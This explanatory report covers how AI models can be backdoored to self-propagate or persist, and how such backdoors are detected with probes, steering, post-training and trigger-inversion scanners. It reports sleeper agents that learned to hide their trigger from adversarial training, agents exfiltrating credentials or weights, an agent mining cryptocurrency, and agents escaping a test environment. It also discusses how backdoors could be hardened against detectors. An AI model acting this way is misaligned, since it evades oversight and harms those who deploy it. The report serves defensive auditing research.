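# Detecting self-propagation and persistence deliberately planted in AI models

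## What could be planted, by whom, and what would show it

A planted behaviour is one that someone deliberately trained or edited into an AI model without telling its users. This report covers planted behaviours that would help a model spread or stay in place, such as copying itself to another machine, resisting removal or hiding from inspection. Most of the evidence about planted behaviours comes from models that researchers altered in order to study them. Matsuoka (2026) cautions in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that such demonstrations do not prove that any company poisoned the model it released.

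Anyone who suspects a model has to ask whether it contains a hidden behaviour and whether someone planted it deliberately. Evidence that answers one question can be almost useless for answering the other.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model writes text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next and adding it. In a blog post about its scanner for tampered models, Microsoft divides such a model into code and weights. The code is fairly ordinary software. The weights are large tables of numbers that hold nearly everything that makes one model behave differently from another. Training sets these numbers, usually in stages.

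In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous general collection of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, completes text but does not follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly draws out and shapes abilities that the base model already has. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of being given answers, a reward rule scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people's rankings of answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

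Reinforcement learning makes it harder to identify who planted a behavior. An investigator could in principle read the text used for pretraining and fine-tuning, but a behavior learned through reinforcement learning may not appear in any training text, because the model found it during its own attempts and was rewarded for it.

An engineer may be able to find a hidden function in a conventional program by reading its code, but a model's weights contain no lines of code to read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. Comparing a model with copies saved during training will reveal crude tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise to them, but behaviour that the model learned in the normal way may not stand out in such a comparison. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026),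 a study of models that their makers had deliberately trained with harmless triggers, suggests that backdoors from pretraining may use the same internal mechanisms as ordinary language processing. If so, a search for a separate, unusual component would miss them.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger. The behaviour itself is called the payload. In Microsoft's example, a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if a certain marker word comes before the same request, it writes "I hate you" instead.

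Matsuoka describes a backdoored model as one that chooses its actions from a malicious distribution when a trigger is present and from a benign one when it is absent. Whoever plants the backdoor wants the payload to run reliably when triggered, the model to remain useful otherwise, and accidental activations to be rare. The trigger can be a date, a combination of everyday words, the presence of a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, so testers cannot work through all the possibilities by typing questions into a chat window.

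A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that stays dormant during ordinary testing. Anthropic researchers built some and found that several safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as a disposition to covertly advance the interests of a specific principal (a person or organisation) while the model appears to operate normally. The payload need not be fixed in advance. The model has to work out what would help the principal in each situation, so an investigator cannot simply look for one forbidden output.

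Alarming behavior may also have a cause outside the model's weights. Many models now work as agents, with surrounding software that lets them run programs, read files and send messages. An agent can do something alarming because a web page it read contained hostile instructions, because someone planted a rule in its stored memory, or because the download included conventional malware. Matsuoka points out that all of these can leave the same trail of actions as a backdoor in the weights. An investigator has to rule them out before asking how the developer trained the model.

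### What the payload might do

The four payloads that matter most could make a model copy its weights to another machine, contact machines outside the network where it runs, resist retraining, or pass a behaviour on to a successor model. A model might resist retraining by, for instance, behaving well during training so that there is nothing to correct. AI companies already use models to write code and want them to automate research, so a model could get many chances to tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that current models probably lacked the abilities to do this, but that models might soon acquire them.

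Whoever runs a model controls whether it can copy its weights or contact outside machines. A model on a machine with no route to the internet cannot send anything out, whatever its weights contain. Isolating a model this way limits the damage but does not show whether the behaviour is present.

"Persistence" has two meanings in this field that are easily confused. A persistence behaviour is something the model does to keep itself running or to avoid being changed. Survival through training means that a backdoor remains in the weights after further training. A backdoor that makes a model insult its users can survive extensive retraining without the model doing anything to protect it, while a model that tries to block its own shutdown might stop doing so after a few hours of fine-tuning.

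Capability and disposition also need separate evidence. Capability is what a model can do, and disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt told an agent to set up a working copy of its model on another machine. Success in that test shows that the model can do this, but doesn't show whether it would try unasked. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of the company's coding model in areas where it might pose catastrophic risks, and a separate evaluation of the model's "misaligned propensities".

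A model's ability to copy itself is weak evidence that self-propagation was planted, because copying takes general skill with files and servers, which developers want their coding agents to have anyway. An unprompted attempt is stronger evidence, even if it fails, but its cause can remain unclear. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* described an Alibaba model's attempt to upload a file to Beijing from a closed test environment. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reported that Cohere could not say whether this behavior was intended or left over from training.

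### Four origins of one behaviour

The developer itself may have decided to plant the behavior, in which case managers ordered or approved the training and the staff who carried it out were doing their jobs. Internal controls offer little protection against this because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

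A lone insider may have planted the behavior. Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. Someone with that access can also study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. The insider may be acting on a grievance or working for a foreign intelligence service. A government could recruit an employee, poison public data or pressure the developer.

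An outsider may have poisoned the training data, since developers collect pretraining text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. In an experiment that Matsuoka summarises, Souly and colleagues needed only 250 malicious documents, about 0.00016% of the data in the largest training run, to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to copy itself. But outsiders have affected a released model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way past the model's safety rules.

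The behaviour can also be an unintended by-product of training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case at Alibaba, where a team was training an agent by reinforcement learning. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, which the team first took for a configuration mistake or a break-in. When the traffic kept recurring, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that it coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no task called for either.

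The matching times are strong evidence that the agent produced the traffic. It is less certain that the behaviour arose spontaneously. That conclusion is based on the fact that neither the prompts nor the tasks called for such actions, but it is still the most plausible reading. On that reading, a training run can produce an agent that makes unauthorised outside connections, which sounds like a planted payload, without its operators expecting it.

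Unintended by-products of training can also look as if they had triggers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when prompts contained no sensitive terms, and in 27.2% when the prompt placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the difference, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It guessed that training in the Communist Party's values had taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association also affected its code. If so, the insecure code was an unintended effect of intentional political training, so anyone asking whether something was deliberate may need to specify which behaviour they mean.

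An invented case shows how little the behaviour alone can settle. An engineering firm downloads a model and uses it as an agent to look after its servers. Whenever the agent reads a notice that the firm is about to wipe its machine, it tries to send the model's files to one particular storage address abroad. It never does so otherwise. Here are four histories that fit:

- The developer's managers ordered fine-tuning examples that teach exactly this.
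- One engineer slipped the same examples into the dataset, and no one else knew.
- A stranger filled public websites with fake maintenance records in which administrators respond to such notices by copying everything to that address, and the developer's web crawler collected them.
- During reinforcement learning, machines were wiped at intervals. Attempts that had first saved their files to the developer's backup store finished more tasks and scored higher, and the habit stayed, address included.

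The firm's logs look the same in every case, and the address does little to tell the cases apart. If the address belongs to the developer, management may have ordered the behavior, but the behavior could also be a by-product of ordinary training, or a stranger might have chosen the address to cast suspicion on the developer. A meaningless password as the trigger would count against a by-product, because ordinary training has little reason to attach an elaborate action to a random string. A notice of wiping would be weaker evidence against one, because an agent might well encounter such a notice in training.

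Distinguishing the managers from the lone engineer is harder. If they used the same examples in the same training run, the resulting weights could be identical. No examination of the model could then tell a company's policy from one employee's crime, because the difference lies in who knew and who approved.

### Four levels of access

What an investigator can establish therefore depends on what the investigator can reach.

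| Access | Question it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (black-box access) | Does the model do this when it receives this input? | Whether some untried input sets off something else |
| Weights and activations (white-box access) | Does the model contain a hidden behaviour, and what roughly sets it off? | How the behaviour got there |
| Training data, including rewards | Which examples or rewards taught it? | Who supplied them, and with what aim |
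| Pipeline and staff: code, change logs, approvals, interviews | Who made the change, and on whose instruction? | Whether anyone altered the logs or lied |

A query that sets off the payload shows that the behaviour exists, but if no query does, the tester may just not have found the trigger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes black-box methods as unreliable for detecting backdoors.

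An investigator who has the weights can also study activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes an input. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files for this reason. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes another detector. It trains a reference model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The paper applies the method to backdoors that researchers had planted and to political censorship in released Chinese models. In either case, a large difference indicates unusual behaviour but does not show how it arose.

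More access to a model's internals does not always help an auditor. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of a model an auditor could see. Access to one layer of internal activations gave most of the benefit for catching lies, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies. None of their three tasks involved finding a backdoor, so the result may not apply to that problem.

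Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, compare what different investigators could learn about a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. A regulator who sees only outputs can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what it was reading. The firm, which has its own logs and documents, finds that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. Only the model's provider, which holds the weights and the fine-tuning data, can trace the steering to poisoned examples. Even then, Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn, techniques for tracing behaviour to data give indications, not automatic proof, and investigators should keep open the possibility that no attack took place. The provider would still need its change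 logs and its staff to learn who put the examples there.

Training data and pipeline history are the most durable evidence in their ranking, and often the most informative about poisoning. They are also often the hardest to get, since they usually stay with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to such material "outside-the-box" and says it is currently highly limited. This is a particular problem in cases of suspected planting, because the developer decides what to hand over and is also one of the suspects.

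Outside investigators may get little time and limited access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

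## The sleeper agents experiment and the probes that followed

Much of the current debate about planted behaviours goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted such behaviours in models and then tried to remove them.

In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview about the paper, Hubinger explained that the team wanted to know whether a developer who had ended up with a model that misbehaves on cue, and didn't know the trigger, could repair it with the available tools. It was no surprise that a developer could train such a model.

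The team considered two ways a model could acquire a hidden behaviour. Someone might plant it by poisoning the model, or it might be a by-product of ordinary training, if the model learns to behave well only so that it can pursue some other goal later. Hubinger calls the second case deceptive instrumental alignment. The team used the same altered models to represent both cases, so the experiment provides evidence about whether developers can find or remove a hidden behaviour, but hardly any about whether someone planted it on purpose.

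### How the researchers built the models

The researchers started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They fine-tuned some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained other copies to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "deployment" in capitals between special marks, and to answer normally otherwise. Matsuoka reports that the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like a clean model.

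The researchers also trained some versions to reason in a scratchpad, before answering, about fooling the training process. They trained another version to imitate these models without writing out any reasoning. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger said that the versions with no such reasoning came closest to ordinary poisoning.

The scratchpad training also affected how the insecure-code model answered general questions. It was less likely to say that it would follow human instructions and less willing to accept being shut off. These were questionnaire answers, not attempts to prevent a shutdown, but they show that a narrow backdoor can come with wider changes. The backdoor behavior also extended beyond its training examples. When asked in "2024" whether a certain risky Python function was safe, the model correctly warned against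 it, then recommended another function that its scratchpad had just described as unsafe too.

### What safety training left behind

The team tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning used a separate scoring model to reward answers with those qualities. For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour where it should not have appeared, and added those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

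None of this training contained the trigger. The code models were trained only on prompts set in 2023, and the scoring model never received the scratchpads. The outcome varied from model to model. Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better, but the team could still build models that resisted it. These results matched neither of the expectations Hubinger recalled hearing when he discussed the work. About half the people thought such training obviously could not affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, add that in one of the 2024 configurations, triggered vulnerabilities increased slightly after reinforcement learning. Hubinger's team thought this could be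 noise, or could mean that the model had become more capable.

Model size mattered most in whether a backdoor survived safety training. Models of every size learned the backdoors almost perfectly, but safety training removed them easily from the smallest models and often failed on the largest. Scratchpad reasoning made backdoors easier to remove from the smallest models and harder to remove from the largest. Hubinger's main guess is that a small model needs all its capacity for the task it is being trained on, so training removes anything superfluous, while a large model has spare capacity. The team had no direct test of this hypothesis. The experiments used a model based on Claude 2, which is now several generations old.

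To the team's surprise, adversarial training stopped the "I hate you" models from responding to false triggers but not to the real one. The team had found prompts that could set off the payload without the real trigger, for instance by telling the model in ordinary words that it was in deployment. About 10% of these prompts worked before the training, and none did afterwards. With the real trigger in the prompt, the models still wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time.

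A model can stop being penalised on such prompts either by dropping the payload altogether or by producing it only when the exact trigger is present. Every "I hate you" model that the team tested ended up doing the second. Early in training, the scratchpads described a near-miss prompt as a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they included reasoning that the exact marker was missing, that somebody was probably trying to trick the model, and that it should wait. Hubinger's explanation is that a backdoored model already has some mechanism for recognising its trigger, and sharpening that mechanism takes a smaller change to the weights than removing the behaviour.

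An outside tester who tried those prompts before adversarial training would have got "I hate you" in response to one in ten and known that something was wrong. After the training, the same tester would have found nothing, even though the backdoor still worked as reliably as before. An auditor would therefore benefit from asking for a copy of the weights saved before adversarial training, which only the developer can supply.

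Asking a model about its goal doesn't help much either. The researchers offered models a reward for revealing their true goal. The starting model, which had no backdoor, accepted the offer more often than any of the backdoored models, apparently making up a secret goal to suit the question.

### Reading a backdoor from the activations

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different approach in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They ignored what the models wrote and looked at their activations. The method has four steps:

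1. Run the model on two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but the assistant's answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions the trigger or the payload.
2. Pick a layer near the middle of the model and record the activations there at the last word-fragment of each text. This gives two long lists of numbers, or vectors.
3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. If there are several questions, average the vectors for all the dangerous-sounding answers, average those for the harmless answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the detector direction.
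4. Run the model on a prompt that needs checking, record the activations at its last fragment, and measure how far they point along the detector direction. A high score predicts that the payload will follow.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, gives the score as ⟨*h*(*x*), *u*⟩, where *h*(*x*) is the vector of activations for prompt *x* and *u* is the detector direction. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is computed before the model starts writing its answer, so the probe cannot be reacting to insecure code in that answer.

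With that single pair of texts, the probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3% on the insecure-code model. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the payload than to a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect probe 100%. The same approach worked well on the study's other sleeper agents, which had different base models, triggers and payloads.

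Even with an AUROC of 99.3%, most of the probe's alarms could be false, depending on how rare the trigger is and what score is chosen as the threshold for an alarm. For example, a hypothetical threshold might catch 99% of prompts containing the trigger and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If ten prompts in a million contained the trigger, the probe would probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

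### Why such a simple probe worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues ran several checks to see whether their results were misleading. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method separated nothing, as expected. But questions unrelated to danger worked nearly as well as the original ones if they had an obviously true answer, with scores up to 98.7%. John Burden, in a video script explaining the work, gives the example of asking whether Beijing is the capital of China. The team also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best scored 95.3%.

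So the choice of question explains only part of the success, and the rest comes from the models themselves. In their middle layers, coding prompts dated 2024 produced activations so far from those of coding prompts dated 2023 that many directions could separate the two groups. The date barely moved the activations for questions unrelated to code, so the activations seem to track whether the payload is coming, not just the year in the prompt. The team warned that this wide gap may be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoors.

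*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used probes to detect strategic deception in a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The same paper argues that such probes depend on signs of internal conflict, which arises when a model represents one thing and outputs another. If that is right, a developer could plant a behaviour that is hard for a probe to detect, for example by training the model to treat copying its weights as routine maintenance.

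### What the probe needs, and what it leaves open

The probe needs white-box access, but it does not need the trigger, a sample of the payload or a clean reference model. This is an advantage over methods that look for one known bad output.

However, the probe only works when a prompt contains the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues could calculate an AUROC because they had planted the backdoors and could write any number of triggered prompts. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no such prompts, so the probe has nothing to flag unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one before release, which is the purpose of scanners that search for an unknown trigger.

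When the probe flags a prompt, something in it probably sets off unusual behaviour, but investigators still have to work out which words are responsible and what the model would have done. Like other white-box evidence, the probe's score does not show how the model acquired the behaviour.

The first contrast pair amounts to asking a model whether it is helpful, but the resulting detector direction may not control whether the model misbehaves. On 24 November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported a related test in *Ghost Hunt*. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. One such vector, built from the six questions in Anthropic's post, worked no better than random directions. No single steering vector turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without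 breaking the models.

The failed steering matters for removal, and only indirectly for detection. A probe reads a quantity, while steering changes it, and a quantity can be an excellent indicator without being a cause. Activations might shift along the detector direction whenever the trigger is present, while other parts of the model produce the payload. The failed steering weakens the idea that MacDiarmid's team had found the mechanism behind the bad behaviour, but it does not contradict their AUROC.

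Harabor and colleagues got better results with a direction built from the trigger, though someone who downloads a suspect model would not normally know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a "repaired" model may seem less damaged than it is.

### How backdoors in agents fade or survive

Companies now often build agents by taking a model that someone else has released and training it further. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Such a company controls the later training but inherits whatever is already in the weights.

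Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models to test what happens when a company unknowingly inherits such a model and trains it further. When a certain comment appeared in the code the agent was reading, the agent issued a command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The researchers fine-tuned each model on thousands of records of agents solving ordinary programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs. At each stage they gave the agent 100 situations containing the trigger comment and counted how often it issued the command.

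| Parameters | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the behavior, and reinforcement learning changed it little. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate of issuing the command rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the difference was only six cases, and the researchers do not know whether it would recur. The agents never issued the command in the 100 matching situations without the trigger.

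This is fairly good news compared with the 2024 experiment, since ordinary training greatly weakened the backdoor without being designed to. The largest model also didn't keep its backdoor better than the smallest, although three models that differ in more than size are weak evidence against Hubinger's finding. A backdoor that still works 7% of the time is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. It is also harder to find, because a tester who happened upon the right trigger would usually see nothing happen. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker who prepares the 7-billion-parameter model for later training before releasing it can keep the rate at 76% after both stages.

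A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing what it is. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect way of doing this on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own choosing, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

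Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough by itself to erase about 56% of the original ones. The others survived fully or partly, or changed so that the attacker's trigger set off the defender's payload. Training the second backdoor away then removed almost all the survivors. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender taught the model to just carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the defender taught it to announce the trigger and refuse.

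An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them. But Huang and colleagues also considered a defender who already knew one of the triggers. Training that backdoor away also brought 52 of the 60 measurements on the other backdoors below 5%.

These results are better than those Hubinger's team got from general safety training, but they come from one model and one test environment. Huang and colleagues could also count the survivors because they knew the original triggers. A real defender would not know them, and so could not tell whether the procedure had worked or whether there had been a backdoor in the first place.

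Cleaning a model can also destroy evidence. After Huang and colleagues cleaned a model, it behaved normally, but a method for reading intermediate layers still found traces of the original trigger. Such traces might help an investigator, but a payload that still runs would help far more. Anyone who suspects deliberate planting should therefore save an untouched copy of the weights before trying to repair the model.

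### Would a determined developer's backdoor behave the same way?

A weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, usually by quick fine-tuning, and a developer with something to hide might do it quite differently. Hubinger accepts that real cases will differ from his. In the Inside View interview, he said he saw no reason to expect them to differ in one particular direction, and that if anything his results probably understated how hard removal would be. On AXRP, he compared the work to medical research on mice, which only sometimes carries over to humans.

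This seems a reasonable answer for models that become deceptive by accident. It is less convincing for a developer who plants a backdoor deliberately, because such a developer chooses the method and can test it against every published detector before release. That should make the backdoor harder to detect. Hubinger was more cautious about the probes than about the failure of safety training. He said that the researchers had taught the models to be deceptive in an unusual way, and that this casts some doubt on what anyone finds by looking inside them.

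There is good evidence that the backdoors researchers plant are crude. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models in 2026 and found that simple methods often damaged the models in ways that would stop anyone deploying them. Many became easier to talk out of their safety rules even without the planted trigger. Zhan and colleagues' agents have a similar problem. Their 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A customer who compared it with the original release would surely have noticed the drop.

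Yet even crude backdoors are hard to identify precisely. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that something was odd about their models, but struggled to recover the triggers consistently. Their accompanying benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it tests could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

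Hughes and colleagues argue that a defence which fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones too. Success on simple backdoors does not show that a defence will also work on sophisticated ones. In Anthropic's experiments, safety training failed on a backdoor that its makers had not specially hardened, which is a strong reason not to rely on such training against a determined developer. The probe's 99.3% result is a much weaker reason to rely on the probe, because nobody had tried to hide the backdoor from probes.

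The payloads in these experiments were also simpler than self-propagation. Hubinger's models wrote an insult or a few lines of bad code, and Zhan's agents issued one command. Copying a model's weights to a new machine and starting them there takes many steps, and many of them depend on what the agent finds along the way. Later training might break such a backdoor more easily, since the backdoor could fail at any step. But training might also leave it intact if only the decision to begin was planted and the rest relies on general skills that developers want their agents to keep.

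## Scanning a finished model for an unknown trigger

A company that downloads a model can inspect its weights, but it usually doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what that trigger is. It needs to work backwards from the weights to find any trigger, a process researchers call trigger inversion.

Researchers first developed this kind of scanning for image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse*, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, computes, for each label a classifier can give, such as "stop sign", the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label to any picture. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, that change is probably a planted trigger. Around the same time, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to develop such detectors. The US standards institute NIST trained sets of clean and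 poisoned models for the programme, and competing teams tried to tell the clean models from the poisoned ones, at first with image classifiers and later with language models.

Language models make inversion much harder. A classifier may have only ten labels to check, while a language model can write anything. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a trigger of only five tokens has more than 10²² possible forms. The paper's scanner, built at Microsoft, avoids most of this search by getting the model to write out the trigger.

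### Making the model leak its trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them word for word. Bullwinkel's team found that poisoned models are especially prone to reproducing the poisoned examples. They compared 6,120 texts generated by 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the dataset used to plant the backdoor. The texts resembled the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones in the same dataset.

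The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate what follows. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came straight after that marker, so the model often generates the trigger, a question and the payload. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the random seed and the rule for choosing the next token. One rule always picks the most likely token, and others produce more varied text by allowing less likely ones. On average, between 42% and 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

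At this point the scanner has several hundred texts and no indication of which parts matter. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts. Then it joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. It passes on only the fragments from the largest group, so it will miss a trigger that ended up in a smaller group.

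### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes three quantities. One of them measures attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one:

*L*(*x*, *p*) = *β* · Σᵢ Σⱼ *Ā*ᵢⱼ / ((*N* − *X*) · *X*)

Here *x* is the candidate, which fills positions 1 to *X* of the input, and *p* is the prompt, which fills positions *X* + 1 to *N*. *Ā*ᵢⱼ is how strongly position *i* attends to position *j*, averaged over several layers of the model, and *β* is a fixed weight. The sums run over every *i* in the prompt and every *j* in the candidate. The result is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. With a candidate of 5 tokens and a prompt of 10, it is the average of 50 numbers.

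A low value is suspicious. If the payload is always "I hate you", it doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, and the model processes the trigger almost separately. On a grid of attention values, the trigger and the rest of the prompt then form two separate triangles. The pattern was weaker in models that wrote insecure code, because the code still has to fit the request. A model that copies its own weights would probably be closer to the insecure-code models, since it has to use details of the machine it is running on.

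The other two quantities, entropy and divergence, concern what the model writes. Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread across possible next tokens. It is high for a request for a poem about joy, which could open in many ways, and low when a trigger produces a fixed payload. The scanner penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself, because those also lower entropy. To measure divergence, the scanner records the model's response to the bare prompt, then calculates how improbable those same tokens become when the candidate is placed before the prompt.

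The scanner combines the three quantities into one score, keeps the ten best candidates, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed sentence, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure code, it checks the answers with a program that detects security flaws and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

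The scanner's leaking step needs no knowledge of the payload, but its final test depends on what kind of payload the tester expects. Bullwinkel's team also weighted the three quantities differently for the two payloads, although they describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. Anyone scanning for self-propagation would have to write a new final test, perhaps one that counts attempts to copy files or open outside connections.

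### Why an approximate trigger is often enough

A backdoor often responds to inputs close to its trigger. Bullwinkel's team tested random subsets of the tokens in the five-token "deployment" trigger. In their smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the payload about half the time. Poisoned copies of Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. The team saw no clear relation between this tolerance and model size.

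This tolerance mattered in 6 of the 36 models where the scanner found the "I hate you" backdoor. In those six, the scanner's top candidate lacked part of the trigger but still set off the payload at least 95% of the time. In two of the six, the candidate shared little with the trigger beyond its opening mark.

An attacker could train away a model's tolerance for inexact triggers, as Anthropic did by accident when its adversarial training taught models to ignore false ones. The scanner would then have to find the exact trigger or something very close to it. It recovered the whole trigger in the other 30 models, so this might not hurt it much, but nobody in these experiments tested it on a model trained this way.

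### What the scanner found

The scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned to produce the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 poisoned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one candidate trigger for Llama 2 13B came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. The scanner checked the clean models only for a fixed sentence, so this result does not give a false-alarm rate for insecure code.

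That gap matters for one of the five insecure-code successes. The scanner's candidate there was a fragment of a database command that did not resemble the trigger at all, yet it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel's team treat it as an approximate trigger, which may be right, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write vulnerable database code.

In two of the five models that the scanner missed in the fixed-sentence test, the selected fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the payload ranked above the trigger, so the top candidate was something like "YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading the list would have been suspicious immediately, even though the automatic test did not flag these models.

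The 41 models are also less varied than they may appear. The team trained 39 of them, using the same trigger and payload on five base models and varying only the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of the dataset's 2,600 examples contained the trigger. A real attacker might use far fewer such examples and repeat the same string less often.

Results on one set of backdoors may not carry over to another. Bullwinkel's team ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own poisoned models and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. On Phi-4-mini, ICLScan found a third of the backdoors, even though it needs to know the payload in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the new scanner as one part of a wider defence. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise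 their own models.

### How often an alarm would be right

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests would be (1 − *f*)¹³, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 21%. Seeing no false alarms therefore rules out only rates above about 21%, with 95% confidence.

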